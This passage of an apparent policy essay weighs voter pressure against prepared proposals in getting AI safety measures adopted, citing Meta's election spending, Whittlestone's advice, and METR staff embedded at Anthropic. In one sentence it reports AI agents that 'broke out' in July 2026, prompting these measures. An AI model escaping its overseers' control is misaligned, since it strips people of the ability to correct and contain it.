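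Pressure from voters may also explain why safety measures are adopted. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections to support candidates friendly to AI, then took back $25 million, possibly because opposing AI regulation had become a losing position. A legislator who sees this and reads polls showing that most people fear AI may vote for outside testing without having a view of their own about the risk. When the public is worried, officials who want to be re-elected already have a reason to support safety measures. The choice between the two strategies is therefore less stark than it sounds, and Whittlestone herself recommends pursuing both.

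She also recommends preparing proposals for the moment when interest returns, and the events of 2026 offer some support for this. Embedded evaluation was close to ready when the agents broke out in July. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months, and the incidents led to its staff working inside the company by mid-October. The incidents led to no rules for slowing the whole industry down, because none were ready. Cimino said in October that the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

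Preparation may not fully explain which measures are adopted, since an evaluator costs a company far less than a slower release. The next serious incident could help show whether preparation or cost matters more. If legislators have a finished bill on pacing by then and still choose more audits, the obstacle was cost, and better drafting would not have removed it.
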